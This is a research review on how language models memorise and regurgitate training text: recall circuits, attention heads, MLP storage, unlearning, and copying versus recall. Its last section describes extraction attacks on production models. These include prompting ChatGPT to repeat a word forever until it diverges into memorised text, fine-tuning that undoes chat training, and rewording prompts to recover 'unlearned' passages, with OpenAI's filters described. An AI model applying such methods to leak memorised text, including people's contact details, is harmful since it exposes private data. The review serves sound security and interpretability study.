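Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, separated the start of recall from its continuation. From about 16 million Wikipedia passages, they kept the 4,047 whose second half the same model reproduced perfectly. They then shortened each prompt until the model no longer continued with the memorised text. One shortened prompt describes someone as a South Korean fencer. The training text continues with a full stop, but the model predicts "who". When the full stop is added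 to the prompt, the model reproduces the rest of the passage.

To study how recall starts, they compared this prompt with a similar one about a sprinter. The model hasn't memorised the sprinter passage, but it does choose the full stop there. To study how recall continues, they added either the memorised token or the model's own choice to a shortened prompt, which gave pairs such as "weightlifter." and "weightlifter who".

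The researchers looked for circuits by swapping activations between the two prompts in a pair. A circuit here is the smallest set of connections between components that produces at least 85% of the effect of swapping everything. The model has about 32,500 connections, and these were the smallest circuits:

| What the swap does | Connections | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model choose the token that starts recall | 141 | 0.43% |
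| Stops recall that has started | 14 | 0.04% |
| Restores recall after the model has left the path | 14 | 0.04% |
| Restores the model's ordinary choice at the start | 1,923 | 5.9% |

Lasy and colleagues treated circuits with more than 5% of the connections as too noisy to analyse, which excludes the last row.

Lasy and colleagues then tried each circuit on the other task, and concluded that circuits that start recall can also sustain it, but circuits that only sustain recall can't start it. Swapping the 141-connection circuit for starting recall cut the share of cases in which the model chose the next memorised token from 97% to 13%, as much as swapping everything did. When tested on starting recall, the circuits for continuing it produced only 41% to 73% of the effect of swapping everything. Even the best of them barely raised the logit of the token that starts recall, from 11.66 to 11.78,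 whereas swapping everything raised it to 13.74. Most of that circuit's effect came from lowering the rival token's logit.

The circuits also worked on other kinds of text, though they were better at stopping recall than restoring it. On web pages, the starting circuit cut the rate of memorised tokens from 91% to 5%. Used in reverse, it brought the rate back up to only 47%.

These comparisons may not isolate memory. Any competent model predicts different words after "weightlifter." and "weightlifter who" because the grammar differs, so the 14 connections may mostly carry the identity of the last token. The activations that make the model choose the full stop come from a passage it has not memorised, so the starting circuit may show how the model ends a sentence, which here happens to trigger recall. The circuits also performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or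 averages. They doubt that the smallest circuit is the whole mechanism, and suggest that a compact circuit triggers recall while the text itself is spread through the model.

### One attention head in the first layer

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied how memories form during training and then tried to remove them. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and counted a passage as memorised if the model could produce its second 32 tokens from its first 32. They called a memorised passage recited if its continuation occurs more than five times in the training data, and recollected otherwise. They left out code and passages with repeated strings, which a model can often complete without remembering them.

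Each training step subtracts some update $u$ from the weights. The resulting change in the loss on a passage $x$ is

$$-\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi(x),u),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step. The cosine is positive if the step helps the model predict the passage and negative if it makes the prediction worse. For updates from the passage itself, the cosine in Pythia-1B averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for passages that the model never memorised. Updates from other text worked against recited passages but hardly affected recollected ones. This may explain why the model needs to see recited passages so often, since the rest of training keeps wearing them away. The wear was strongest in the lowest layers.

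Eichin and colleagues then set to zero the parameters that had contributed most to memorisation. In Pythia-1B, zeroing about one parameter in 50,000 stopped nearly all recall and raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. Most of these parameters were in attention layers, so the researchers next switched off whole heads, one at a time, in the three attention layers that seemed most involved.

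In models with up to 1 billion parameters, switching off a single attention head made most of the memorised passages impossible to extract. Without head 0 in layer 0, the first layer, only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected passages were still extractable. Switching off most other heads made little difference. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, perhaps because larger models have several copies of the mechanism.

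The head may be less specialised than it appears from these numbers. Removing it raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, a 28% rise in perplexity. A passage counts as extractable only if all 32 tokens are right. If removing the head spoiled 7% of tokens at random, the chance of getting all 32 right would be $0.93^{32}$, or about 10%, which would leave about six of the 64 passages extractable. Removing a head that helps to predict all kinds of text could therefore produce this result, even if the head had no special role in memory.

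### Recall that depends on many heads

Some heads also matter more than others in larger models. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, examined six model families with up to 32 billion parameters. They replaced one head's output at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and checked how far the model strayed from the memorised text. The important heads were largely the same for passages of one kind, such as code, and a small set mattered for most kinds. The important heads were at similar depths within a model family, but their depth differed between families. These findings do not show that any single head is indispensable.

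Chen and colleagues also added random noise in the first layer. Later layers removed part of the noise, but less well for memorised passages than for other text. Exact recall seems to depend on more delicate processing than ordinary prediction, although it often still works when one word of the prompt is changed.

Removing many heads at once also disrupts recall. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) searched for heads that they could remove without harming predictions on a set of Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, they removed 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of passages the model could reproduce from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, while perplexity on the articles improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing 729 random heads reduced the number of passages to 330 but raised perplexity to 147, so it also badly damaged the model's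 ability to predict text.

The researchers repeated the search with a different benchmark and found a different set of heads, which again reduced recall substantially. They concluded that memorisation is spread across the attention layers.

The gap between the two highest logits shows how strongly a model favours its top prediction. In GPT-2-XL, removing the heads cut this gap from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised text, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text. Exact recall apparently depends on strong predictions at every step, and different sets of heads can contribute to them. But the evidence is correlational, and the pruned model may also have lost abilities that neither benchmark measures.

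### Rebuilding the text with general language ability

Memorised passages often differ from other text in other ways, such as being more repetitive or formulaic, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of memorisation. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by training two nearly identical models from the same partly trained version of Pythia. The control model continued on the original training data, while the treatment model continued on the same data with certain passages inserted at regular intervals. If only the treatment model could recite a passage, the inserted text must have made the difference.

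The researchers collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages, news articles, code and other texts published after the Pile. They also made a version of each with its tokens shuffled.

Later Pythia checkpoints memorised longer stretches of the inserted text, and usually memorised ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. General knowledge of language therefore seems to help with memorising. If a model only linked each passage to an unusual string of tokens, the shuffled passages should have been easy to memorise, since they contain many such strings.

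One exposure was not enough for long passages. At the largest batch size tested, even a model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite only about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage after seeing it once, and about 5 tokens of a shuffled one. (Some text that models seem to memorise after one exposure is really a template or pattern that they can complete anyway.)

#### Tokens that don't depend on the trigger

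Huang and colleagues call a prompt that sets off recall a trigger. They used activation patching to find which memorised tokens depend on the trigger. While the treatment model recited a passage, they replaced its internal state at one trigger position in one layer with the state from a random text, then checked whether the next memorised token changed.

Many tokens stayed the same no matter where the researchers intervened, and the proportion that depended on the trigger fell as the recitation went on. Tokens often depended on nearby grammar instead. For example, a direct object depended on its verb, and a closing bracket on its opening bracket. In passages without a clear structure, tokens depended more on rare words in the trigger, which fits what Stoehr and colleagues found.

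Of the tokens that did depend on the trigger, most still did in the middle layers, where models tend to represent meaning more than exact wording. This may be why a trigger doesn't have to be exact. Pythia-6.9B could continue the opening of the first Harry Potter novel even when "Mr and Mrs Dursley" was changed to "The Dursley family", or when their address was changed to Oak Street.

Huang and colleagues infer that a model may memorise only some of a passage's tokens and fill in the rest with ordinary language prediction. But their patching did not change the text that the model had already recited. If a model has learned which words follow each line of a poem, the first line it recites can cue the second. The second line would then seem independent of the trigger even though it came from memory. They also intervened at only one place at a time, so if two words in the trigger were each enough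 to identify the passage, changing either one alone would have no effect.

#### Patching between two models

A model can predict some tokens in a memorised passage without any memory of the passage. In an experiment with 160-million-parameter models, researchers compared a model that had memorised certain passages with a control model that had never seen them. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the roughly 2,000 tokens they analysed from 120 of these passages.

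For the other three quarters, the researchers inserted the treatment model's internal states into the control model. Inserting them at the last layer produced the next memorised token 85% of the time, which confirms that the two models' internal states are largely interchangeable. But no intervention at a single layer made the control model produce four memorised tokens in a row. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the information is spread across many tokens.

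They also measured how much of each layer's work the control model could do with its own weights. For an MLP layer, they recorded how often the control produced the memorised token under three conditions:

- $p_{\text{none}}$: the control's MLP runs on the control's own input.
- $p_{\text{in}}$: the control's MLP runs on the treatment model's input.
- $p_{\text{out}}$: the treatment model's MLP output replaces the control's.

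The layer's score is then

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}.$$

If the three rates are 10%, 34% and 50%, for example, $R$ is 24/40, or 0.6. The control's MLP can then do 60% of what the treatment model's MLP does, even though it was never trained on the passage. The researchers calculated the same score for attention layers.

Most layers scored above 0.5. The lowest scores, around 0.3, were in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, which probably store some of the memorised text. High scores in the other layers show that the two models process information in similar ways, but they don't show that the information comes from general language ability, because the input to a later layer already contains whatever earlier layers have recalled.

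### Memorising with frozen attention heads

Huang and colleagues also tested which weights have to change for a model to memorise a passage. They trained only the MLP layers of the 160-million-parameter model. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model could recite about 40 tokens of it on average, around 80% as many as it could with all weights trainable. When the passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, the model memorised nothing, whether they trained only the MLP layers or only the attention heads.

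They conclude that memorisation requires changes to the MLP layers but can mostly reuse attention heads that developed on ordinary text. The comparison slightly favours the MLPs because they contain 35% of the model's weights, while the heads contain 17%. Freezing a head's weights also doesn't freeze its attention pattern, because changes in the MLPs alter the input to later heads.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, by Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), supports a similar division of labour. They trained small transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. General knowledge can't help predict random bits, so a model can predict the next bit only by remembering the string.

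In one experiment, researchers trained models with a single attention layer on one set of strings and then on another, until the models had forgotten the first set. They then combined the new attention weights with the old MLP weights. The hybrid could predict the original strings better than chance, so the old MLP must have stored information about them.

Given the attention layer's output, a simple classifier was more than 80% accurate at identifying which of 1,000 new strings the model was processing. It was less than 50% accurate when given the MLP's output. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the attention heads convey which string the model is processing and the MLP stores what comes next. When they set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the strings.

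The division may be less clean in a language model, which has to do much more than identify strings of bits. But such a division would explain why some heads matter so much for recall even though most of the memorised text is probably stored elsewhere.

### Recovering text after unlearning

If recall depends on general language ability, it should be hard to remove a memorised passage without harming that ability. Huang and colleagues tested three removal methods on GPT-Neo 125M. Gradient ascent trains the model to give the passage a lower probability. Sparse fine-tuning, which Stoehr and colleagues also used, changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning switches off 0.1% of the neurons.

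After applying each method, the researchers tried about 1,000 variations of the original prompt. Some started or ended at a different point in the passage, while others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 50, that matched the memorised text:

| Method | Original prompt | Best prompt with a different start or end | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
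| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the researchers could recover in full rose from 22% to 56%. In one case, the model no longer completed a California court notice after gradient ascent, but it produced the whole continuation again when the researchers replaced the opening words "NOT TO BE" with "stay".

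The averages probably overstate how much text the models retained, because they use the best of many attempts and some of the longer prompts contained part of the answer. But these problems don't easily explain the full recoveries. The training seems to have blocked particular ways of retrieving the text without removing it from the model.

Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text. Given the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it made up a line and then repeated an unrelated saying about travel. Given several more lines of the poem, it completed the rest correctly. Huang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause of the repetition. It may have begun because the pruned model could no longer find the next line, much as reasoning models loop when they can't find the next step. Copying heads could then have kept the repetition going.

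### Do the two positions conflict?

Model size explains part of the disagreement. The strongest evidence for individual components comes from models with at most 1 billion parameters, and the search for a single crucial head failed in larger ones. But Huang and colleagues did most of their patching on a model with 160 million parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The findings are easier to reconcile if they describe different parts of the process. Attention heads may help identify the passage, partly from its rare words. MLP layers then supply much of the text, and general language ability fills in the words the model could predict without memorising them. Disrupting the attention heads' role in identifying the passage would stop recall without erasing the passage, so a different prompt might still recover it.

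On this account, both positions are too strong in their simplest form. A head can be necessary for recall without storing any of the text. General language ability can't fully explain recall either, because the control model failed to predict three quarters of the memorised tokens. The treatment model must have stored something during its extra training, and some layers seem to hold more of it than others.

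Researchers still disagree about whether memorised text can be removed without damaging the model. Eichin and colleagues stopped nearly all recall by zeroing a tiny share of the parameters, with little effect on other text. Huang and colleagues think removal without damage will be very difficult. To find out who is right, researchers could repeat the ablation and then try reworded prompts. They should also test passages that were not used to choose the parameters, since Eichin and colleagues used the same 64 passages to choose the parameters and to test the result.

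### Are the heads involved in recall also induction heads?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Stoehr et al., Lasy et al. and Eichin et al. don't report prefix-matching scores for the heads they identified.

The test would be easy to run. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes one for a different set of heads, which help a model agree with an answer the user has suggested. The researchers measured prefix matching and copying for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Seven heads scored in the top 5% on both measures, and none of them was among the ten heads most involved in agreement.

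The evidence so far is indirect, and most of it suggests that recall doesn't need induction heads. Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that memorised random strings, even though the standard induction circuit requires two attention layers. The rare-word head in GPT-Neo is in the second layer, so it could in principle be an induction head, but it attends to rare words across the prompt rather than to the token after an earlier match to the current one.

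Memorising can come at the expense of copying. In one two-layer model from *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez et al., 2022), a head that had learned fixed associations between particular tokens seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely, although the model was tiny.

The first-layer head in Pythia is the hardest case to interpret. It can't be a standard induction head, because no attention layer comes before it, but it could be a previous-token head that induction heads in later layers depend on. If so, removing it would also disable those heads, which might stop recall. Recall might also stop because the model had lost word-order information that it needs for all kinds of text. Measuring the later heads' prefix-matching scores with and without the first-layer head would show whether they depend on it. If they do, researchers could remove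 only the induction heads and test whether the model still recites the passages.

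## How far copying from context and recall from weights overlap

The standard test for regurgitation checks whether a model's output matches its training data, but not how the model produced it. If the prompt already contains the continuation, or a pattern that determines it, the model can produce the match by copying, and the passage still counts as memorised. Memorising duplicated documents also seems to weaken a model's ability to copy. When a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, either the prompt or the weights can determine the answer, but not both.

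### Text that only seems memorised

Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked whether a model can memorise a passage after seeing it once. Pythia-6.9B could complete some passages that seemed to occur only once or twice in its training data. The researchers took the rarest 6% of the passages it had apparently memorised and sorted them by hand:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
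| Template | 54% | Program code in which the prompt supplies the names that fill the gaps |
| Variation | 21% | Bible verses that differ slightly from other copies |
| Induction | 17% | Rows of numbers, each one higher than the number above it |
| Composition | 8% | Medical abbreviations, each followed by its full name |

Some of these passages had many near-copies in the training data, which a search for exact matches missed. In other cases, a checkpoint saved before training reached the passage could already produce the text or something close to it.

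Copying heads could most easily produce the inductive passages. These make up 17% of the rarest 6% of passages the model had apparently memorised, or about 1% of the total. The true share may be higher, because the researchers didn't classify the more common passages.

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, put such text in a separate category. They looked at every passage where Pythia models, given 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 32. They call a passage reconstructed if it repeats a short sequence or counts upwards in regular steps, as a chapter index does. They divide the other passages into recitation and recollection by number of copies, using the same split as Eichin and colleagues.

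Reconstruction behaves differently from the other two categories. As models grew from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, recollection rose from 4.5% to 11.3% of memorised passages, while reconstruction's share barely changed. Even the smallest models were evidently good at extending simple patterns. Passages in the other two categories were more likely to be extractable when the prompt was hard to predict, perhaps because unusual wording occurs in only one place and so identifies what comes next. Unpredictable prompts didn't make reconstruction more likely, which makes sense if the model is continuing a pattern in the prompt.

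Suppose a web page in the training data contains the list *page 1 of 9 page 2 of 9* and so on, and each word or number is one token. Given the first 12 tokens, ending with *page 3 of 9*, a model continues with *page 4 of 9 page 5 of 9 page 6 of 9*, which matches the web page exactly. This text is therefore $k$-extractable with $k=12$, but a model that had never seen the page would almost certainly write the same thing. Real tests require longer continuations, but a longer list would also meet that requirement.

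However, simple copying can't produce the whole list. An induction head can supply *page*, which has followed every *9* so far, and *9*, which has followed every *of*. It can't supply *4*, because only *1*, *2* and *3* follow *page* in the prompt. It also can't supply the *of* after *4*, because *4* hasn't appeared before. The model has to extend the pattern as well as repeat it, so reconstruction is broader than copying.

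### Separating copied text from memorised text

The simplest precaution is to discard prompts that already contain the start of the continuation. When Huang and colleagues measured how much of a passage a model had memorised, they excluded any prompt containing the continuation's first eight tokens. This removes exact repeats but not the list above, because *page 4 of 9 page 5 of 9* appears nowhere in the prompt.

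The rule that Prashanth and colleagues use does catch the list. It tries different step lengths and checks whether the items at each step stay the same or change by a fixed amount. With a step of four, it finds:

| Starting at | Every fourth token | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | page, page, page, page | Constant |
| Token 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rises by 1 |
| Token 3 | of, of, of, of | Constant |
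| Token 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | Constant |

But the rule is so strict that one extra heading in the middle of the web page's list would break the pattern and move the passage into another category, even though the model could still copy or infer most of it.

A better method is to compare the model with a control that never saw the passage, as Huang and colleagues did. If both give the list a probability of 0.9, its appearance in the training data made no difference. If the model gives a phone number a probability of 0.9 and the control gives it one in a million, the model has memorised the number. This comparison works for any kind of pattern, including those nobody has written a rule for.

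Training a second model is expensive, so researchers may use an earlier version of the same model instead, but that version may also be worse at extending patterns. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, reconstruction increased suddenly about 86% of the way through training. A version from before that point might fail on a complicated template, and researchers would then wrongly infer that the later model had memorised it.

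### Attention patterns in guessed and recalled text

If some extractable passages come from the prompt and others from the weights, the model's attention should differ between them. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tested this in *Guess or Recall?* by training small image-recognition networks to sort passages into categories from attention weights alone. They treated each layer's weights as an image, a grid with a row for every token and a column for every token it can attend to. When one stretch of text repeats another, the high weights form a diagonal line.

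The networks did poorly with the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, often confusing recollected passages with recited or reconstructed ones. Dentan and colleagues got better results with three categories: text the model hasn't memorised, text it can guess because the prompt largely determines it, and text it recalls. On a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect sorting, the score for the hardest category to recognise was about 53 under the old scheme and 84 under the new one.

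Most of that improvement came from merging recited and recollected text into one category. When the researchers did this but kept the strict rule for reconstruction, the networks did almost as well as with the broader guessing category. The result is therefore good evidence that text with a clear pattern looks different inside the model, but it does little to show exactly where that category's boundary should be.

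For guessed passages, the most informative attention was in the lower layers, where diagonal lines in the attention maps connected the continuation to the prompt. For recalled passages, it was in the upper layers and linked each token to the few just before it. This fits the idea that the model copies guessed passages from the prompt and retrieves recalled ones from its weights. But diagonal lines appear wherever text repeats, even if the next-token prediction doesn't depend on them, and the researchers didn't disable any part of the model to test whether it did.

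Dentan and colleagues suggest that the rare-word head Stoehr and colleagues found in GPT-Neo mainly helps with text the model can guess, and may matter less for other kinds of memorisation. Code made up 54% of the passages in the GPT-Neo study, and its strict syntax makes it easier to guess.

### How duplicated documents damage copying

Models learn to copy from context when text repeats within a passage. Training on the same whole document at different points can weaken this ability. The earlier copy usually isn't in the context, so the model can't copy from it, but it can memorise the document.

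In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once and 10% from a small set of documents it saw many times. They measured the harm from repetition by effective size, the size of a model trained without duplicates that performs equally well. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size trained without duplicates.

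The harm was greatest at a middling number of repeats. If a large amount of text appears only a few times, the model can't memorise it. If a tiny amount appears thousands of times, memorising it takes little capacity. In between, memorising is possible but costly, and training still rewards it. The researchers illustrate this with rough numbers. Halving the effective size of an 800-million-parameter model raises its loss on new text from 2.0 to 2.2. If it also predicts the repeated 10% perfectly, its average loss is

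$$0.9\times 2.2+0.1\times 0=1.98,$$

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at everything else.

Copying suffered more than general performance. The researchers gave models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measured how well they predicted it. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful repeat count, the damage was:

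| Measure | Reduction in effective size |
|---|---|
| Predicting new text | At most 15% |
| Prefix-matching score | 32% on average |
| Copying the paragraph | Up to about two thirds |

In the worst cases, two-layer models didn't improve at all with further copies of the paragraph. A one-layer model trained without duplicates gave the ending of "Potters" a probability above 97% at its last three appearances, while one trained with duplicates gave it less than 4%. One-layer models can't contain the standard induction circuit, so duplicates must also harm simpler forms of copying.

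The evidence about induction heads themselves is less consistent. Their prefix-matching scores fell disproportionately when a small share of the data consisted of duplicates, but not across the whole range tested. In a two-layer model, there was no clear evidence that the induction head had become less active or that other heads were interfering with it.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the general harm in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeating the experiment with a newer architecture and an amount of text suited to each model's size. Duplicates again made up 10% of the tokens, and the damage was again greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst case for a model with 34 million parameters was a set of about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. For a model with 344 million parameters, it was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155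 times. At its worst, the larger model performed like one trained without duplicates on only 67% of the computing power.

Chudnovsky and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted new text, so their results don't confirm that duplicates damage copying in particular. They also reproduced a similar peak in linear regression, a simple statistical method with no attention heads. Duplicates can evidently cause the general harm without damaging induction heads, and the loss of copying may be one effect of a wider competition for capacity.

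Even so, the 2022 results are hard to reconcile with the view that regurgitation is copying from context. The damage to copying peaked at about the point where models could predict the repeated documents almost perfectly. If recall depended mainly on copying from context, it should have declined too.

### Steering between copying and recall

A prompt may contradict what a model has learned. For example, a document in the prompt may place Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas when the model learned that it is in Antarctica. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tried to control which answer three small models gave.

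They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same false answer. One sentence stated it as a fact about the subject, such as "Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of Americas". The other mentioned it in an irrelevant remark about gardening. Across thousands of pairs, they averaged the model's internal vectors for each kind of sentence and took the difference, $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the internal vector $h$ while the model answered a question:

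$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v,\qquad v=\mu_{\text{irrelevant}}-\mu_{\text{relevant}}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the model treat the false answer as irrelevant and pushes it towards recall. A negative $\alpha$ pushes it towards copying.

Inducing copying took an intervention strength of 3, compared with 30 for recall. The copying intervention worked at the false answer, the subject or the end of the prompt, with little effect on fluency. The recall intervention worked only at the false answer, where it made the output noticeably less fluent. During this intervention, attention to the false answer fell and attention to the subject rose, after which the true answer became more likely.

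But copying wasn't easier in every sense. These are the best success rates on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | Steered to recall: true answer | Steered to copy: false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

The experiment also made the two directions unequal. The models were instructed to copy the answer from the context if they could find it there, so steering them towards recall meant overriding that instruction. The researchers tried only steering strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, so the tenfold gap is a rough estimate.

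The true answer was still available while the model was copying the false one, which is the more useful finding for understanding regurgitation. When the intervention reduced attention to the copied text, the model could often produce the answer it had learned instead. This suggests that copying from context and recall from weights compete to determine the output. However, these answers were only a few words long, and recalling a whole paragraph may work differently.

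### What added context does to memorised text

If copying and recall compete, extra text in the prompt might suppress memorised passages. Many applications add such text by retrieving documents related to a user's question. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, using about 50,000 web passages. They gave three models the start of each passage, either alone or after a document, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the passage's next 32 tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was above about one in nine million, an average of 61% per token.

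The table shows what happened when they added the most closely related document from their collection. The last two columns follow from the totals and overlaps they report:

| Model | Prompt length | Extractable alone | No longer extractable | Newly extractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 32 tokens | 116 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 659 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 tokens | 87 | 22 | 9 |
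| OLMo-2-7B | 128 tokens | 582 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon-7B | 32 tokens | 44 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon-7B | 128 tokens | 571 | 16 | 12 |

Most passages remained extractable, especially when the prompt was long. Nearly all the changes were in passages near the threshold. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses more passages than it exposes. That holds for short prompts in Llama and OLMo, but with 128-token prompts the related document exposed more passages than it suppressed in both models. Retrieval is therefore a poor defence against regurgitation. Formatting the prompt as a chat reduced extraction much more than adding a document did.

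The measurement problem also affects the published examples. The researchers show four passages that became extractable only with an added document. In one, the prompt contains a complete forum post about a computer game and the beginning of a second copy, so the model can copy the rest. Another is a numbered list of objects in a PDF file. Its probability rose enormously even though the added document was unrelated. A third consists of lines from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" that don't appear in the prompt, so the model must have recalled them.

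One of the passages that a document suppressed is also a pattern, a series of error messages whose line numbers rise by two. Some of the changes in the table may therefore be changes in copying. The researchers would have to remove such passages and count again to find out how context affects recall.

### Copying and recall within one answer

A model can produce some of the text that extraction tests count as memorised by copying or extending its context, but regurgitation as a whole isn't copying from context. The damage from duplicated documents and the steering experiments both suggest that copying and recall are at least partly separate. The two could still share components. For instance, a head that copies could also help with recall by keeping track of names.

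Copying and recall can also alternate within a single answer, as when a model recalls a song's first chorus and copies the later ones from its own output. Recall becomes easier as it proceeds, because each correct token the model writes gives it more text to continue from. In the table above, Llama-3-8B could complete more than five times as many passages from 128 tokens as from 32.

Copying can also trigger recall. If a user pastes the first line of a poem and asks what it means, the model may quote the line in its answer and then continue into the second line, which it memorised in training. Even a single copied token might be enough, since Lasy and colleagues found that adding one full stop to a prompt could trigger the rest of a memorised passage.

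Classifying individual tokens as copied or recalled would be more informative than classifying whole passages. Researchers who remove a model's induction heads to test recall could measure the probability of each token in a memorised passage, supplying the correct preceding text at every step so that an error doesn't affect later predictions. If induction heads only copy from context, the probability should fall mainly for tokens that can be predicted from earlier context, such as the second mention of a name. If it falls just as much for words that are new to the context, induction heads must also contribute to recall.

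## Extraction attacks, and why a repeated word can release training text

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It wrote the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. Most of that text was nonsense, but some of it matched web pages word for word. They call this switch "divergence".

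The finding seems to connect repetition with regurgitation, but the training text appeared only after the model had stopped repeating the word. If copying heads caused the leak, we would expect them to keep the model repeating the word.

### How much training text ChatGPT released

OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues checked its output against a nine-terabyte corpus they merged from four public collections of training text, including the Pile. They counted an output as memorised only if it contained 50 consecutive tokens that also appeared in the corpus. To choose that length, they compared news articles written after the collections were assembled with the older text. Apart from quotations, no article shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with it, and they doubled this to be safe. They also discarded trivial matches such as lists of numbers.

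The corpus misses some training text. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found that 150 were memorised, but they had identified only 70 by checking against the corpus.

The researchers spent $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo and recovered more than 10,000 different passages. An updated version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171. The longest was over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others were complete poems or somebody's contact details. Of the outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

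Memorised passages made up about 3% of the model's output under this attack, compared with 0.02% when the researchers gave it random snippets of Wikipedia to continue. One explanation is that training the model as a chat assistant made memorised text harder to extract without erasing it. To test this, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and prompted two models with all but the last 50 tokens of each. The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages. A related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation completed 75%.

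The 2025 study extracted memorised text without repetition. Further training undid gpt-3.5-turbo's chat behaviour, and memorised passages then made up at least 4.3% of its output, depending on the training examples. Repeating a word is therefore just one way to get past chat training. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' unlearning experiments, a different prompt often recovered text that a model had apparently forgotten.

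### What OpenAI changed

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and published three months later. *Bye Bye Bye*, by Dropbox security researchers Breitenbach and Wood (2024), reports that around that time OpenAI began to reject prompts containing long runs of a single token. ChatGPT also began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

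In January 2024, Breitenbach and Wood found that the filter was too narrow and that GPT-4 was also affected. OpenAI extended the filter to repeated phrases of several tokens on 29 January and set a time limit on very long answers.

Their evidence of leaked training text is weaker than the original study's. GPT-3.5 produced sentences from a software manual, but the longest match they list is 43 tokens, just under the 50-token standard. GPT-4 produced a passage of Genesis that closely followed one modern translation, though not every time. The 2025 study reports that its version of the attack did not work on GPT-4.

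Filters and time limits make the attack harder to carry out through OpenAI's service, but they don't change the model's weights. The model still contains the memorised text and whatever makes it stop repeating.

### Whether later models still diverge

Other models also abandon the repeated word, often more than half of the time. They rarely go on to memorised text:

| Model | Runs that diverged | Memorised text |
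|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 0.35% of tokens in diverged runs |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | 69% | about 0.2% of diverged text |
| Gemini 2.5 family | 59% | about 0.2% of diverged text |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 0.2% of all outputs |

The first row comes from the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who traced the Gemini text to 23 documents. Google measured the newer Gemini models itself, and its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a single figure for memorised text across both generations. The last row comes from *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025), which tested 500 repetition prompts on Llama 2 70B. A rate of 0.2% means one of the 500 outputs contained a memorised passage.

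Some models may not diverge. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports an informal comparison in which Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged while GPT-5-mini kept repeating, but the researchers did not look for training text. None of these tests covers the leading models of 2026.

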